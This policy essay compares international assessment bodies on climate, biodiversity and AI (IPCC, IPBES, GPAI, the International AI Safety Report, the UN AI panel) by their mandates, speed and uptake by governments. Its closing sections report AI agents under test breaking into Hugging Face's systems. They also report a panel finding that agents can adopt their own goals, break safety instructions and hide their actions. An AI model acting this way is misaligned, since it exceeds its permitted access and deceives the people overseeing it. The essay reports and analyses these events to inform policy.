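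The American Institute of Physics stresses that nearly all the delegates were scientists, sometimes from a small country's weather service, and that scientists expect an objector to give a credible reason. The IETF's chairs require the same by rule. In 1990 the authors could also, in effect, veto changes that would have made the text meaningless. Governments feared an embarrassing collapse, and they avoided complete deadlock only by accepting the working groups' summaries unchanged.

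Moving the bargaining over policy elsewhere also helped. Brazil and Mexico distrusted the IPCC because few developing countries took part in it, and in 1990 they pressed the UN General Assembly to take over the treaty negotiations. The panel spent heavily to widen its membership. In 1989 it paid for 85 trips by experts from developing countries, and by 1995 the number of non-OECD countries at its plenary had risen from 14 to 98.

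Governments formally hold every means of control over the IPCC that Johnson's theory of insulation identifies, so the panel's independence is mostly of the practical kind that Lall measured. That independence covers the science but not policy. In the talks that produced the 1992 climate convention, the United States refused binding emissions targets, and the final text had none.

### What governments did with the findings

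Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the climate convention, told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have signed it without the IPCC. Ripert thought the panel had taught many officials about the problem and so made them more willing to negotiate. He was well placed to judge, though not detached, since he had chaired the panel's committee on developing countries. Agrawala had also worked for the panel, in 1994 and 1995.

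The behavior of people outside the IPCC is better evidence of its authority. Fossil-fuel lobbyists spent large sums attending its sessions and attacking its authors, which would have been a waste if its reports had no influence. Environmental groups wrote their own climate assessments in the 1980s, but by 1997 they had stopped and were citing the IPCC instead. Authority had become more concentrated rather than diluted, because people who disagreed about almost everything else had come to treat one body's reports as the reference.

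Governments took up some parts of the IPCC's work far more than others. Negotiators adopted the methods the IPCC and the OECD had developed for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions, and these became the accepted basis for developed countries' reports under the climate convention. The summaries on climate science also had a strong effect, often through a single sentence. The reports on how to cut emissions had much less effect. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they were broad, vague and disconnected from practical problems, and the panel should have enlisted experts from industry, as the ozone assessments did.

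### The Global Biodiversity Assessment

The Global Biodiversity Assessment grew out of a July 1992 recommendation by the scientific advisory panel of the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects. The panel called for a worldwide review of what scientists knew about biodiversity. UNEP approved the project in May 1993, and the GEF paid $3.3 million. UNEP (1995) launched the 1,140-page report in Jakarta on November 14, 1995, presenting it as an independent, peer-reviewed assessment by more than 1,500 experts.

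The assessment was a spin-off in the strict sense, because an intergovernmental organization ran it, but the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty signed in 1992, had not asked for it. Scientists filled nearly all the posts, and the organizers consulted governments only occasionally, when checking drafts. Despite this independence, the assessment took 40 months from the advisers' recommendation to publication, compared with 38 months for the IPCC's first report, partly because UNEP assigned too few staff and was late with contracts.

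Governments' reactions are easiest to see in what the treaty's members did that autumn. In September 1995 the committee that gives them scientific advice met in Paris and accepted a draft of the assessment. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *SBSTTA 1 Recommendation I/6* (1995), from the same meeting, proposed a different periodic report. The treaty's own secretariat would write it under the guidance of the treaty's governing bodies, and it "may also reflect the views of the scientific community". According to the research center GDRC, the treaty's members called for this report at their Jakarta meeting, where UNEP launched the assessment.

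*From the GBA to the IPBES* (Hrabanski and Pesche, 2015) concludes that government representatives received the Global Biodiversity Assessment poorly and left it out of the work of the Convention on Biological Diversity because it lacked a political mandate. A year after the assessment's launch, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed that the convention's scientific committee still had no source of advice with standing comparable to the IPCC's.

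The GEF judged the project more favorably. Edberg (2014), in *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, rated its outcomes "Satisfactory" for the fund's evaluation office, crediting the project with completing the report and distributing it, including 2,300 copies of the book and about 4,000 of the summary. But she found no specific effects on governance that resulted directly from it. The evaluation she reviewed dated from February 1996, three months after the launch, and its author asserted that countries were already using the assessment but named none. The two verdicts are compatible because the fund got the book it had paid for, but there is no good evidence that governments acted on it.

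The missing mandate may not be the whole explanation. Ten of the thirteen chapters were about biology, and the main message was how little scientists knew. They had described about 1.75 million of an estimated 13 to 14 million species. The organizers had also decided not to make policy recommendations because they feared preempting the treaty's members, whereas the participants at Bellagio had used their independence to propose numbers.

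### How governments built IPBES

The biodiversity platform, IPBES, began work in 2012, seventeen years after the Global Biodiversity Assessment was published. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment took place between the two. It was larger than the first assessment and still independent, but it involved international organizations, several environmental treaties and private donors from the start.

| | Global Biodiversity Assessment | Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | IPBES |
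|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–1995 | 2001–2005 | Since 2012 |
| Average cost per year | $1.1 million | $3.2 million | $8 million (projected in 2013) |
| Main funders | The GEF | The GEF, foundations, the World Bank and others | Member governments, voluntarily |
| In charge | Scientists | A board of 49 people, with a separate panel of scientists | A plenary of member states |

A plenary of states governs IPBES. A ten-person bureau supervises the administration, and a panel of government-nominated experts oversees the scientific work. Both bodies follow the UN's usual regional balance. The assessments draw on the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, which the Global Biodiversity Assessment had left out and the Millennium Assessment had used very little. Among the founding members, most rich countries wanted to include scientific organizations and recognized campaign groups,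 while several developing countries insisted that only states should govern.

The biodiversity treaty's members now deal with IPBES much more formally than they dealt with the 1995 assessment. In December 2024 the IPBES plenary approved the summaries of two assessments, one of them on "transformative change", and accepted their chapters. Earlier that year, according to the campaign group Third World Network, the treaty's members had adopted a formal decision asking their scientific committee to consider the platform's findings and develop recommendations from them. Such a request guarantees the findings a place on the agenda, although governments may still not act on them.

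The British chemist Robert Watson helped lead most of these bodies. He co-chaired the Global Biodiversity Assessment, chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002, co-chaired the Millennium Assessment's board, and became a vice-chair of IPBES. Governments received these projects very differently, which suggests that the standing of the scientist in charge does not explain the difference.

### Does a mandate bring uptake?

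The ozone treaties are a counterexample to what both pairs seem to show, that governments use an assessment only if they have asked for it. In the 1980s scientists assessed the damage to the ozone layer with little government involvement and few procedural rules, and governments still signed a treaty in 1985 and agreed to limits on the damaging chemicals in 1987. Agrawala attributes this to politics. The United States and most other OECD countries wanted an agreement, the main industry groups had stopped opposing one, and the chemicals mattered far less to the economy than fossil fuels do. When powerful governments already want to act, a report they did not ask for may be enough.

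A mandate from governments does not guarantee that they will act. Governments have approved the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence for three decades, and nearly all of them pledged to limit emissions in Paris in 2015, yet the American Institute of Physics judges that averting catastrophe will take much more. Emissions might have grown even faster without the panel, but governments can accept a finding in full and still decline the costly restraint it implies, as the theory of small outside bodies predicts.

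Climate and biodiversity provide only two pairs of earlier and later bodies to compare, and the pairs are not independent. The designers of IPBES had the IPCC as a model, and people moved between the projects. In both fields the later body had more money and more research to draw on, so it might have done better under any rules.

The timing also differed. The IPCC reported before a climate treaty existed, and its findings helped to start the negotiations. The Global Biodiversity Assessment came out after the biodiversity treaty, whose secretariat and scientific committee had their own plans, so it might have had much the same cool reception even if governments had commissioned it. A better test would compare how the same governments received two reports on the same subject at about the same time, one with a government mandate and one without.

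## The record of the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started outside any intergovernmental organization, and its founders wanted it to be an IPCC for artificial intelligence. It had majority voting and independent experts, but few governments used its work, and the OECD absorbed it in 2024, about four years after its launch.

### From panel to partnership

On June 7, 2018, Canada and France called for an international study group that could become a "global point of reference" for research on AI (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). That December they announced an International Panel on AI. The Prime Minister of Canada published a proposed mandate for the panel to conduct analysis "to guide AI policy development" and write reports at its members' request. The French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel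 on Artificial Intelligence*, went further by having participating countries commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

Every G7 country except the United States supported the idea. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reports that White House officials feared the group would harm American technology firms, even though its recommendations would bind nobody. The founders then dropped the word "panel" from its name. Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the part of the OECD that hosted GPAI's secretariat, explains in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that the Trump administration wanted no association with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and climate change. He treats the new name as a result of American membership. But WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported the change while the United States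 was still the only G7 country that had not joined, so the other countries probably changed the name to persuade it to join.

The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in late May 2020. Its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology", according to *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (The Public's Radio). GPAI launched publicly on June 15 with 15 founding members, including the European Union, India and Singapore.

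The Global Partnership on AI took about 18 months to set up after it was announced, slightly longer than the UN's AI panel later took, although no rule required Canada and France to wait for the United States. They could have started with the six willing G7 members. Presumably they thought the partnership would carry little weight without the country that led the field, so Washington had something close to a veto over a body it had not joined.

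Washington also influenced the mandate. It favored placing the secretariat at the OECD and basing the work on the OECD's 2019 AI principles. According to Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?*, it also demanded a sentence that kept GPAI from setting norms. That sentence appears in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) and confines GPAI to applying AI and the OECD principles rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy". Two paragraphs earlier, however, the document commits GPAI to assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information in words that closely follow the IPCC's description of its role, so members could read the mandate in two ways.

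### Who decided, and who paid

The OECD's secretariat organized the governments' meetings and had to stay out of the substance of the experts' work. Two national centers supported the experts. CEIMIA, in Montreal, served the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. The other center, at the French research institute Inria, served those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialization, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. Japan later added a third center in Tokyo.

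On paper, the Global Partnership on AI avoided the problems of consensus. Under its 2022 terms, the Council, which included every member government, voted only if a member objected, and decisions then needed a two-thirds majority. Experts took part as individuals and without pay. Each working group was solely responsible for its reports, and governments could comment on drafts but could not block publication. Governments kept control at an earlier stage by appointing the experts and approving the themes and projects.

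In practice, governments were reluctant to outvote one another. Backovsky and Bryson describe the Tokyo meeting of November 2022, where members spent an "inordinate amount of time" failing to persuade one government to accept another country's application. The terms the Council approved at that meeting would have let two thirds of members overrule the objector.

Members funded the secretariat through equal, voluntary contributions. The Canadian and French centers depended on their own governments, and projects relied on offers of money or staff. The terms also let any member block a center from accepting significant outside support for a project. Lall links outside partners of this kind to independence in practice.

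### How the design caused trouble

Wyckoff traces the first difficulty to the centers. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and their centers organized all the substantive work, so other members came to see GPAI as belonging to its two founders. Formally, the other members had more say than this suggests, since they all sat on the Council that approved the projects. The 2022 terms also invited the OECD into every working group and allowed members to support projects through their own national institutes. These provisions may have come too late, or mattered less than having the people who ran the projects in Montreal and Paris.

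The centers also complicated fundraising, because one government can rarely give money to an institute that belongs to another. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The need for steady funding became clear only gradually, and by then uncertain budgets had led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the early work.

By 2024 each member's share for the secretariat was €54,000 a year. If all 29 members had paid in full, that would have raised about €1.6 million, not counting whatever Canada, France and Japan spent on their centers. Wyckoff estimates, without giving a breakdown, that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in total. His annual figure falls between the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's average of $3.2 million and the $8 million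 that IPBES projected in 2013. He adds that founders must either take the money from other programs or accept it from rich countries and technology companies, which usually attach conditions.

Experts and governments disagreed about what GPAI was for, and more money would not have settled the dispute. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, as the original proposal implied. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments would make policy in places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Wyckoff thinks this misunderstanding frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs.

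Backovsky and Bryson describe the same dispute from the experts' side. They write that, for at least its first three years, GPAI's steering committee interpreted the sentence about norms to mean that experts could not study AI governance at all. Organizations such as the UN usually gather experts briefly to answer specific questions. GPAI instead told its experts to choose their own problems, then picked among their proposals without explaining its choices. It was slow to say what kind of output it wanted and eventually settled on reports. At the first two annual meetings, the experts mostly sat in the audience, cut off from the governments they were supposed to advise. Japan improved matters when it hosted the third.

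Backovsky and Bryson blame "national interference" for much of this. The committee's membership complicates their explanation. Digital Watch counts five government members and six from outside government, so the experts' side had a narrow majority on the body that read the mandate so strictly. The five governments could still have blocked a broader reading if the committee already needed two thirds to decide, as it did under the 2022 terms.

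Like the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, GPAI's experts chose their own subjects and worked without any government waiting for their findings. But GPAI's mandate discouraged them from recommending anything like the limit on warming that the climate group proposed.

### What it achieved by 2024

GPAI grew from 15 to 29 members in four years, adding countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Wyckoff calls this growth GPAI's most demonstrable success and credits Canadian and French diplomacy.

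The partnership's record on uptake is much weaker. Backovsky and Bryson say that some of the experts did excellent work, but name no government that acted on it. Meanwhile the OECD, advised by its own expert group, ONE AI, produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, a way to define and track AI incidents, and a collection of tools for problems such as biased training data. The classification scheme became a basis for organizations' risk management frameworks, and the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in words very close to the OECD's. Experts who wanted their work to matter gradually moved toward the OECD.

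This comparison fits poorly with the theory that small outside bodies move faster. Although GPAI could vote and the OECD decides by consensus, the OECD's work reached users sooner. The OECD had a stable budget, staff who could work on the substance, and committees of officials who had asked for the results. The need for consensus, which GPAI's voting rule removed, was not GPAI's main problem.

Much of this evidence comes from Andrew Wyckoff, who is not a neutral judge. He led the OECD's science and technology directorate for more than a decade, according to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*. That directorate hosted GPAI, and he oversaw the creation of the OECD's own working party on AI. He retired in July 2023, according to his profile on the OECD's AI site, *Andrew Wyckoff*, but his essay praises work done under him and welcomes the OECD's takeover of a rival. Joanna Bryson has a different stake,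 because Germany nominated her to GPAI's first group of experts. Wyckoff and Bryson agree that GPAI's purpose was unclear and its experts were frustrated, which makes those points more credible than either author's explanation.

Wyckoff thinks GPAI needed to move closer to an established intergovernmental organization, while Backovsky and Bryson want an international AI body with more independence than GPAI ever had. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. They attribute its success to a secretariat that is insulated from politics and combines technical with political work. In 2003 the agency's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no nuclear weapons in Iraq, contradicting the United States. Their argument supports independence but not GPAI's original design, which separated technical from political work and left the technical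 work to two national institutes. A full defense of that design is hard to find.

### The merger

Some governments were at least willing to consider keeping GPAI separate. The agreement for the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat was due to expire in December 2023, and talks on a replacement failed. Members extended the existing agreement for six months and formed a working group, initially of 18 governments. In its concept note on the merger, GPAI (2024) reports that the group offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. Members chose the second option on March 7, 2024.

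The final text went to ministers on June 26 and would count as approved if nobody commented within two days. GPAI announced the merger in New Delhi in early July. All 38 OECD countries and six others became members with equal rights.

| | Before (2022 terms) | After (2024 concept note) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, including new members | Two-thirds majority, with a vote only if someone objects | Consensus |
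| Reports | Expert groups are responsible, and governments may comment | Member governments must approve anything that carries the GPAI name |
| Secretariat's role | Organizes governments' meetings | Drafts reports with the experts |
| Secretariat's money | Voluntary equal shares, €54,000 per member by 2024 | The OECD's core budget, plus €20,000 from each member that does not already contribute to it |

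GPAI thus gained a dependable budget and direct access to officials who write AI policy, but gave up majority voting and its experts' freedom to publish. A typical report now goes to the Plenary, a meeting of all members, first as an outline and then for approval. The Plenary meets about twice a year, though it can also decide in writing between meetings. Experts can still run projects outside the official program, but under a separate "affiliated" brand and without money from the partnership's budget. Governments have three weeks to comment on each project proposal.

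The founders of the International Energy Agency designed it in 1974 to avoid much the same procedures. But the Global Partnership on AI had been slower than the organization it joined, so governments stood to lose little speed from the move.

### What the merged partnership has produced

The need for consensus limited the content of the partnership's first ministerial declaration and delayed its adoption. At a meeting in Belgrade on December 4, 2024, someone suggested mentioning UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. According to the summary record by GPAI (2025), the chair left the reference out because members had not agreed on it during the drafting. Everyone supported the remaining text, but adoption had to wait because one delegation needed more time for approval at home.

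Slovakia planned to host the next ministerial meeting on November 25 and 26, 2025, and to have ministers adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a different event on those dates, an AI forum with a high-level summit and two meetings on education. It is unclear why the plan changed. The OECD's list of ministerial texts, *GPAI Declarations*, includes no text after the Belgrade one.

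Ministers met in New Delhi on February 20, 2026, during a larger AI summit, and the two chairs issued a summary instead of a negotiated declaration. They welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the membership to 46 countries and the EU, so the consensus rule has not stopped the partnership from growing. The summary (GPAI, 2026) lists plans to track national AI policies, publish live data on computing capacity and investment, build a toolkit for governments writing AI policy, and study AI in agriculture. The chairs praise the partnership's "growing relevance and influence" but name no government that changed a policy because of its work.

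Some of this work has since appeared in *Agentic AI in organisations*, which the OECD published in September 2026 and files under both GPAI and its own AI series. The paper uses interviews to examine how organizations deploy and govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. It offers evidence for later policy discussions, so it is too early to look for its use in policy.

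The clearest sign of use comes from companies. At the G7's request, the OECD built a voluntary system for AI developers to report how they manage risks under a code of conduct that the G7 had agreed during Japan's presidency. The system opened in February 2025, and 25 reports came out that year. In *Inside AI risk management* (2026), Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo count 31 more between June and September 2026. The increase partly reflects a redesign in May, which simplified the form and invited smaller firms and companies that use AI to take part.

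GPAI deserves only part of the credit for the reporting system. Its ministers support the system and want to improve it, but the G7 commissioned it and OECD staff designed it, so it would probably exist without the partnership. The merger's more distinctive effect is that eight countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and Singapore, now help set the OECD's AI program on the same terms as OECD members.

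## Two scientific assessments of AI compared

GPAI's founders wanted an IPCC for artificial intelligence, and two later projects have come closer to one. The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Because he helps lead both, differences in their speed and reception probably come more from the institutions than from him.

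### A report with one chair

At Bletchley, 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), dated November 2, announced that Britain had commissioned Bengio as chair and would run the secretariat. The planned report would summarize existing research, recommend no policies and come out before the next summit.

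The working rules followed on February 1, 2024. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. The UN and each government that attended the summit nominate an adviser to comment on drafts. If the advisers cannot agree after meeting, the chair decides, and an adviser who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix.

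Ireland's adviser used this right in 2024, noting that the general tone of the interim report was "excessively negative" (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Carnegie Endowment). In a body that decides by consensus, the same complaint could have delayed the text.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a team of more than 30 writers and several rounds of review for the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. National nominees, senior scientists, campaign groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then commented on a combined draft. The writers incorporated the comments they thought appropriate.

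Neither the commission nor the rules name a budget. Most governments have little control over the report, but it depends heavily on the British government, which supplies most of the staff. The 2026 edition lists nine people in the secretariat from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and five from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. In January 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) committed Britain to providing the secretariat until participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, but a year later the project had not moved.

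### A panel of forty

The UN panel has a much broader scope. The UN General Assembly asked the panel's 40 members to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. They can also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose any conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. At their first meeting, on March 3, 2026, the members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. They met in person in Madrid in April, after Spain offered to host them.

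Governments appoint the members but do not edit their findings. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". A secretariat coordinated by the UN's digital office provides logistical and other support. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

The UN panel's funding is tighter. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The instruction left the panel dependent on a UN budget that the Assembly cut sharply that December.

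The Assembly appointed the members on February 12, 2026, in a vote requested by the United States. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favor, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

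Six months earlier, the United States had let the panel's terms pass by consensus. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegation demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it. Washington may have grown more hostile over the following months, or it may have objected more to the list of names than to the idea of the panel. If the Assembly had needed consensus to appoint members, either the United States or Paraguay could have left the panel without members.

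Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. It supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, saying he had close ties to Russian state institutions and managed a large state-owned bank.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who picks the authors | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
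| Who settles the wording | The chair | The panel |
| What governments can do | Nominate advisers, who comment and may record dissent | Appoint members, give their views, end the mandate |
| Who pays | Britain provides most of the secretariat | The existing UN budget and voluntary gifts |
| Duration | No fixed term | Members serve until February 2029, with a review of the mandate from late 2027 |

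### Where the time went

The Safety Report first appeared as an interim report, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) dates to May 2024, between six and seven months after Bletchley. The UN panel's preliminary report, released on July 1, 2026, took 21 months. The dates of the steps in between show that time spent writing accounts for very little of the difference.

| Step | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
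|---|---|---|
| Decision | November 2, 2023 | September 22, 2024 |
| Agreeing the rules | 91 days | 338 days |
| Choosing the authors | No separate stage | 170 days |
| Writing the first output | 90 to 120 days | 139 days |
| Decision to first output | 6 to 7 months | 21 months |

If setting up the UN panel had taken only 91 days, as it did for the Safety Report, and the panel had then written at its actual pace, it would have published in under eight months. So the delay came almost entirely from agreeing the mandate and choosing the members.

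Disagreement among governments explains only part of the delay. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, talks on the mandate began on January 17, 2025. By then 117 days had passed without a formal meeting, and there was no text for anyone to veto. Twelve rounds of consultations and readings followed up to mid-June, five of them on the first full draft. The fourth revision came out on July 17, and the Assembly adopted the final text 40 days later. The actual bargaining, from the first consultation to the last revision, took about six months.

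Choosing the members took almost as long, this time because the UN held an open competition. It opened its call for candidates 30 days after the resolution and kept it open for 36 days. Reviewing the applications, which came from over 140 countries, and drawing up a balanced list took another 96 days. Bengio, by contrast, could invite the people he wanted to write for the Safety Report. The Secretary-General released the list on February 4, 2026, 500 days after the Assembly had decided to create the panel, and remarked that "AI is moving at the speed of light," according to UN News' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026).

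The comparison makes the Safety Report look slightly faster than it was, because British officials must have prepared the Bletchley announcement before the summit, and the count leaves out those weeks. But the UN also had a head start, since an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023 had already recommended a scientific panel. The UN panel's job was also easier in one respect. By the time it started, Bengio had overseen two full editions of a similar report, and the panel could draw on plenty of recent synthesis. On the other hand, it had to cover seven broad subjects, from the economy to child safety.

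Both projects worked to political deadlines. The interim Safety Report was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Under the rules, the full report was due in the last quarter of that year. It came out on January 29, 2025, a few weeks late but in time for the Paris summit in February. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) followed on February 3, 2026, shortly before the summit in India. The UN panel released its report five days before governments met in Geneva for their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for that meeting, but the panel called its report "preliminary". According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

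A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report added two short "key updates" between editions because capabilities had kept changing since January 2025. The first came out on October 15, 2025, and the *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on November 25. The UN panel's equivalent is the thematic brief.

### The September brief

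Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The UN panel published a brief on the incident on September 21, between seven and twelve weeks after it ended. UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal (one its makers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

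According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

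The brief is the best evidence so far that a UN body can be quick when governments do not have to approve its text. Even the IPCC's fast-track Technical Papers took about six months. The brief also dealt with the conduct of a leading American company while the American government opposed the panel's composition. Under line-by-line approval, the United States could have blocked it or bargained over every sentence.

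The panel was fast partly because it did less checking. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would appear while world leaders were in New York. Tony Oweke points out in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. He contrasts the panel's yearly cycle with IPBES's three years and the IPCC's six to seven, which are notoriously slow but leave time for extensive review. The subject also suited Bengio, whose Safety Report already had a chapter on loss of control. A brief on AI's effect on farming in a dozen countries might well have taken longer.

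Two days after the brief came out, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which he published on his own website, he cited recent cases of AI agents acting against instructions, called uncontrolled frontier AI an "unprecedented threat" and urged governments to act. The panel's mandate is non-prescriptive and excludes military AI, while the Council deals with war and peace. Listeners may not always know whether he is speaking for the panel or as an individual member.

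### The Carnegie case for two reports

In August 2024, when the UN panel was still only a proposal in a draft, Pouget and colleagues argued for having two assessments with overlapping subjects, despite the apparent duplication. Their paper grew out of a workshop held that July by Carnegie and the University of Oxford, and starts from the claim that no single institution can do the whole job.

The qualities people want in an assessment conflict with one another. Involving many governments makes them more likely to accept the result, but it slows the work and makes its purpose less clear. A narrow focus on the most advanced models allows technical depth, but many countries care more about missing out on AI's benefits. If the report also covers access to those benefits, governments have more to disagree about, and countries worried about safety may think it plays down the risks. Relying on peer-reviewed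 research improves rigor, but much of the newest information is unpublished and belongs to companies.

Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two different reports. The UN would produce a broad one on a cycle of several years, written jointly by scientists and governments, much like the IPCC's. It would be slow, but officials would learn the subject and feel some ownership of the findings. A separate body of independent scientists would publish a narrow report on advanced AI every year. They suggested housing it permanently at the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD, or the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organizations. They expected the UN to struggle if it tried to run both, and they advised only loose coordination, for example through shared advisers.

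They also warned the UN against a third option, a purely technical report written by scientists under its auspices. Such a report might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

In spring 2025, while governments were negotiating the panel's terms, the Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the text by a two-thirds vote, giving governments a say without giving any one of them a veto. The final resolution contains no such council. There are now two annual AI assessments by independent scientists and none that requires slow intergovernmental approval, so nobody is testing whether such approval would win governments' support on AI, as it seems to have done on climate.

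Only the difference in subject remained from the proposed division. The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered, and concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI. Bengio and colleagues explain that they did this partly to complement the UN panel. This separation lasted about seven months, until the panel chose loss of control, which is clearly within the Safety Report's scope, as the topic of its first brief.

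The two assessments overlap but do not yet dilute each other, because they agree. Both describe the same problem, that policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. A company that dislikes one assessment therefore cannot cite the other against it. But Bengio heads both bodies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. If he has misjudged something, both may repeat the mistake, and critics who distrust him have a reason to dismiss both.

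### What the critics object to

Pouget and colleagues admired the Safety Report's interim edition but listed several weaknesses. It covered only advanced general-purpose models, leaving out tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms that already affect many people. It addressed risks but not benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain wrote the procedures alone. The British government says the chair and the national advisers agreed on the procedures. Both accounts may be true if the advisers accepted rules that Britain had drafted.

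The report's base in the AI summits has since become less secure. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published in July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues complained that the summits still depend on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, which limits their lasting effect on policy. The criticism comes partly from insiders, since the paper's other authors include Bengio and two of the Mila staff from the Safety Report's own secretariat.

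The American government is also less visibly involved than before. It attended the Bletchley summit, and the first rules gave it a seat among the advisers. The 2026 edition's list of countries that nominated advisers includes every other country from Bletchley, plus New Zealand, but not the United States, though the list may be incomplete. American academics and companies took part in the second edition, so the report still has access to the people who know most about the leading models.

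Critics of the UN panel mostly question its independence. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the preliminary report does not show the panel to be independent of either industry or governments. States appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list, and the reports have to be ready for a diplomatic meeting whose date the panel does not control. The appointments seem the more serious problem because, although governments have no say over the wording, the choice of members can shape a report before it is written, as the dispute over Russia's nominee shows. The deadline is less troubling, since the Safety Report also has one.

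More openness would address some of this. The resolution requires donors' gifts to be public, but members must only disclose their interests, and the resolution doesn't require those disclosures to be published. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain's delegate asked them to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreement, and to publish them. In October 2026, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson still complained of "structural opacity" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

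They mainly criticize the September brief. They think the panel treated a company's failure to supervise its own test as a technical puzzle about AI models, and neglected the ordinary remedy of holding the company liable. The panel partly answers this in its summary, which begins with neglected cybersecurity and recommends incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The criticism about liability stands, because the summary does not mention it.

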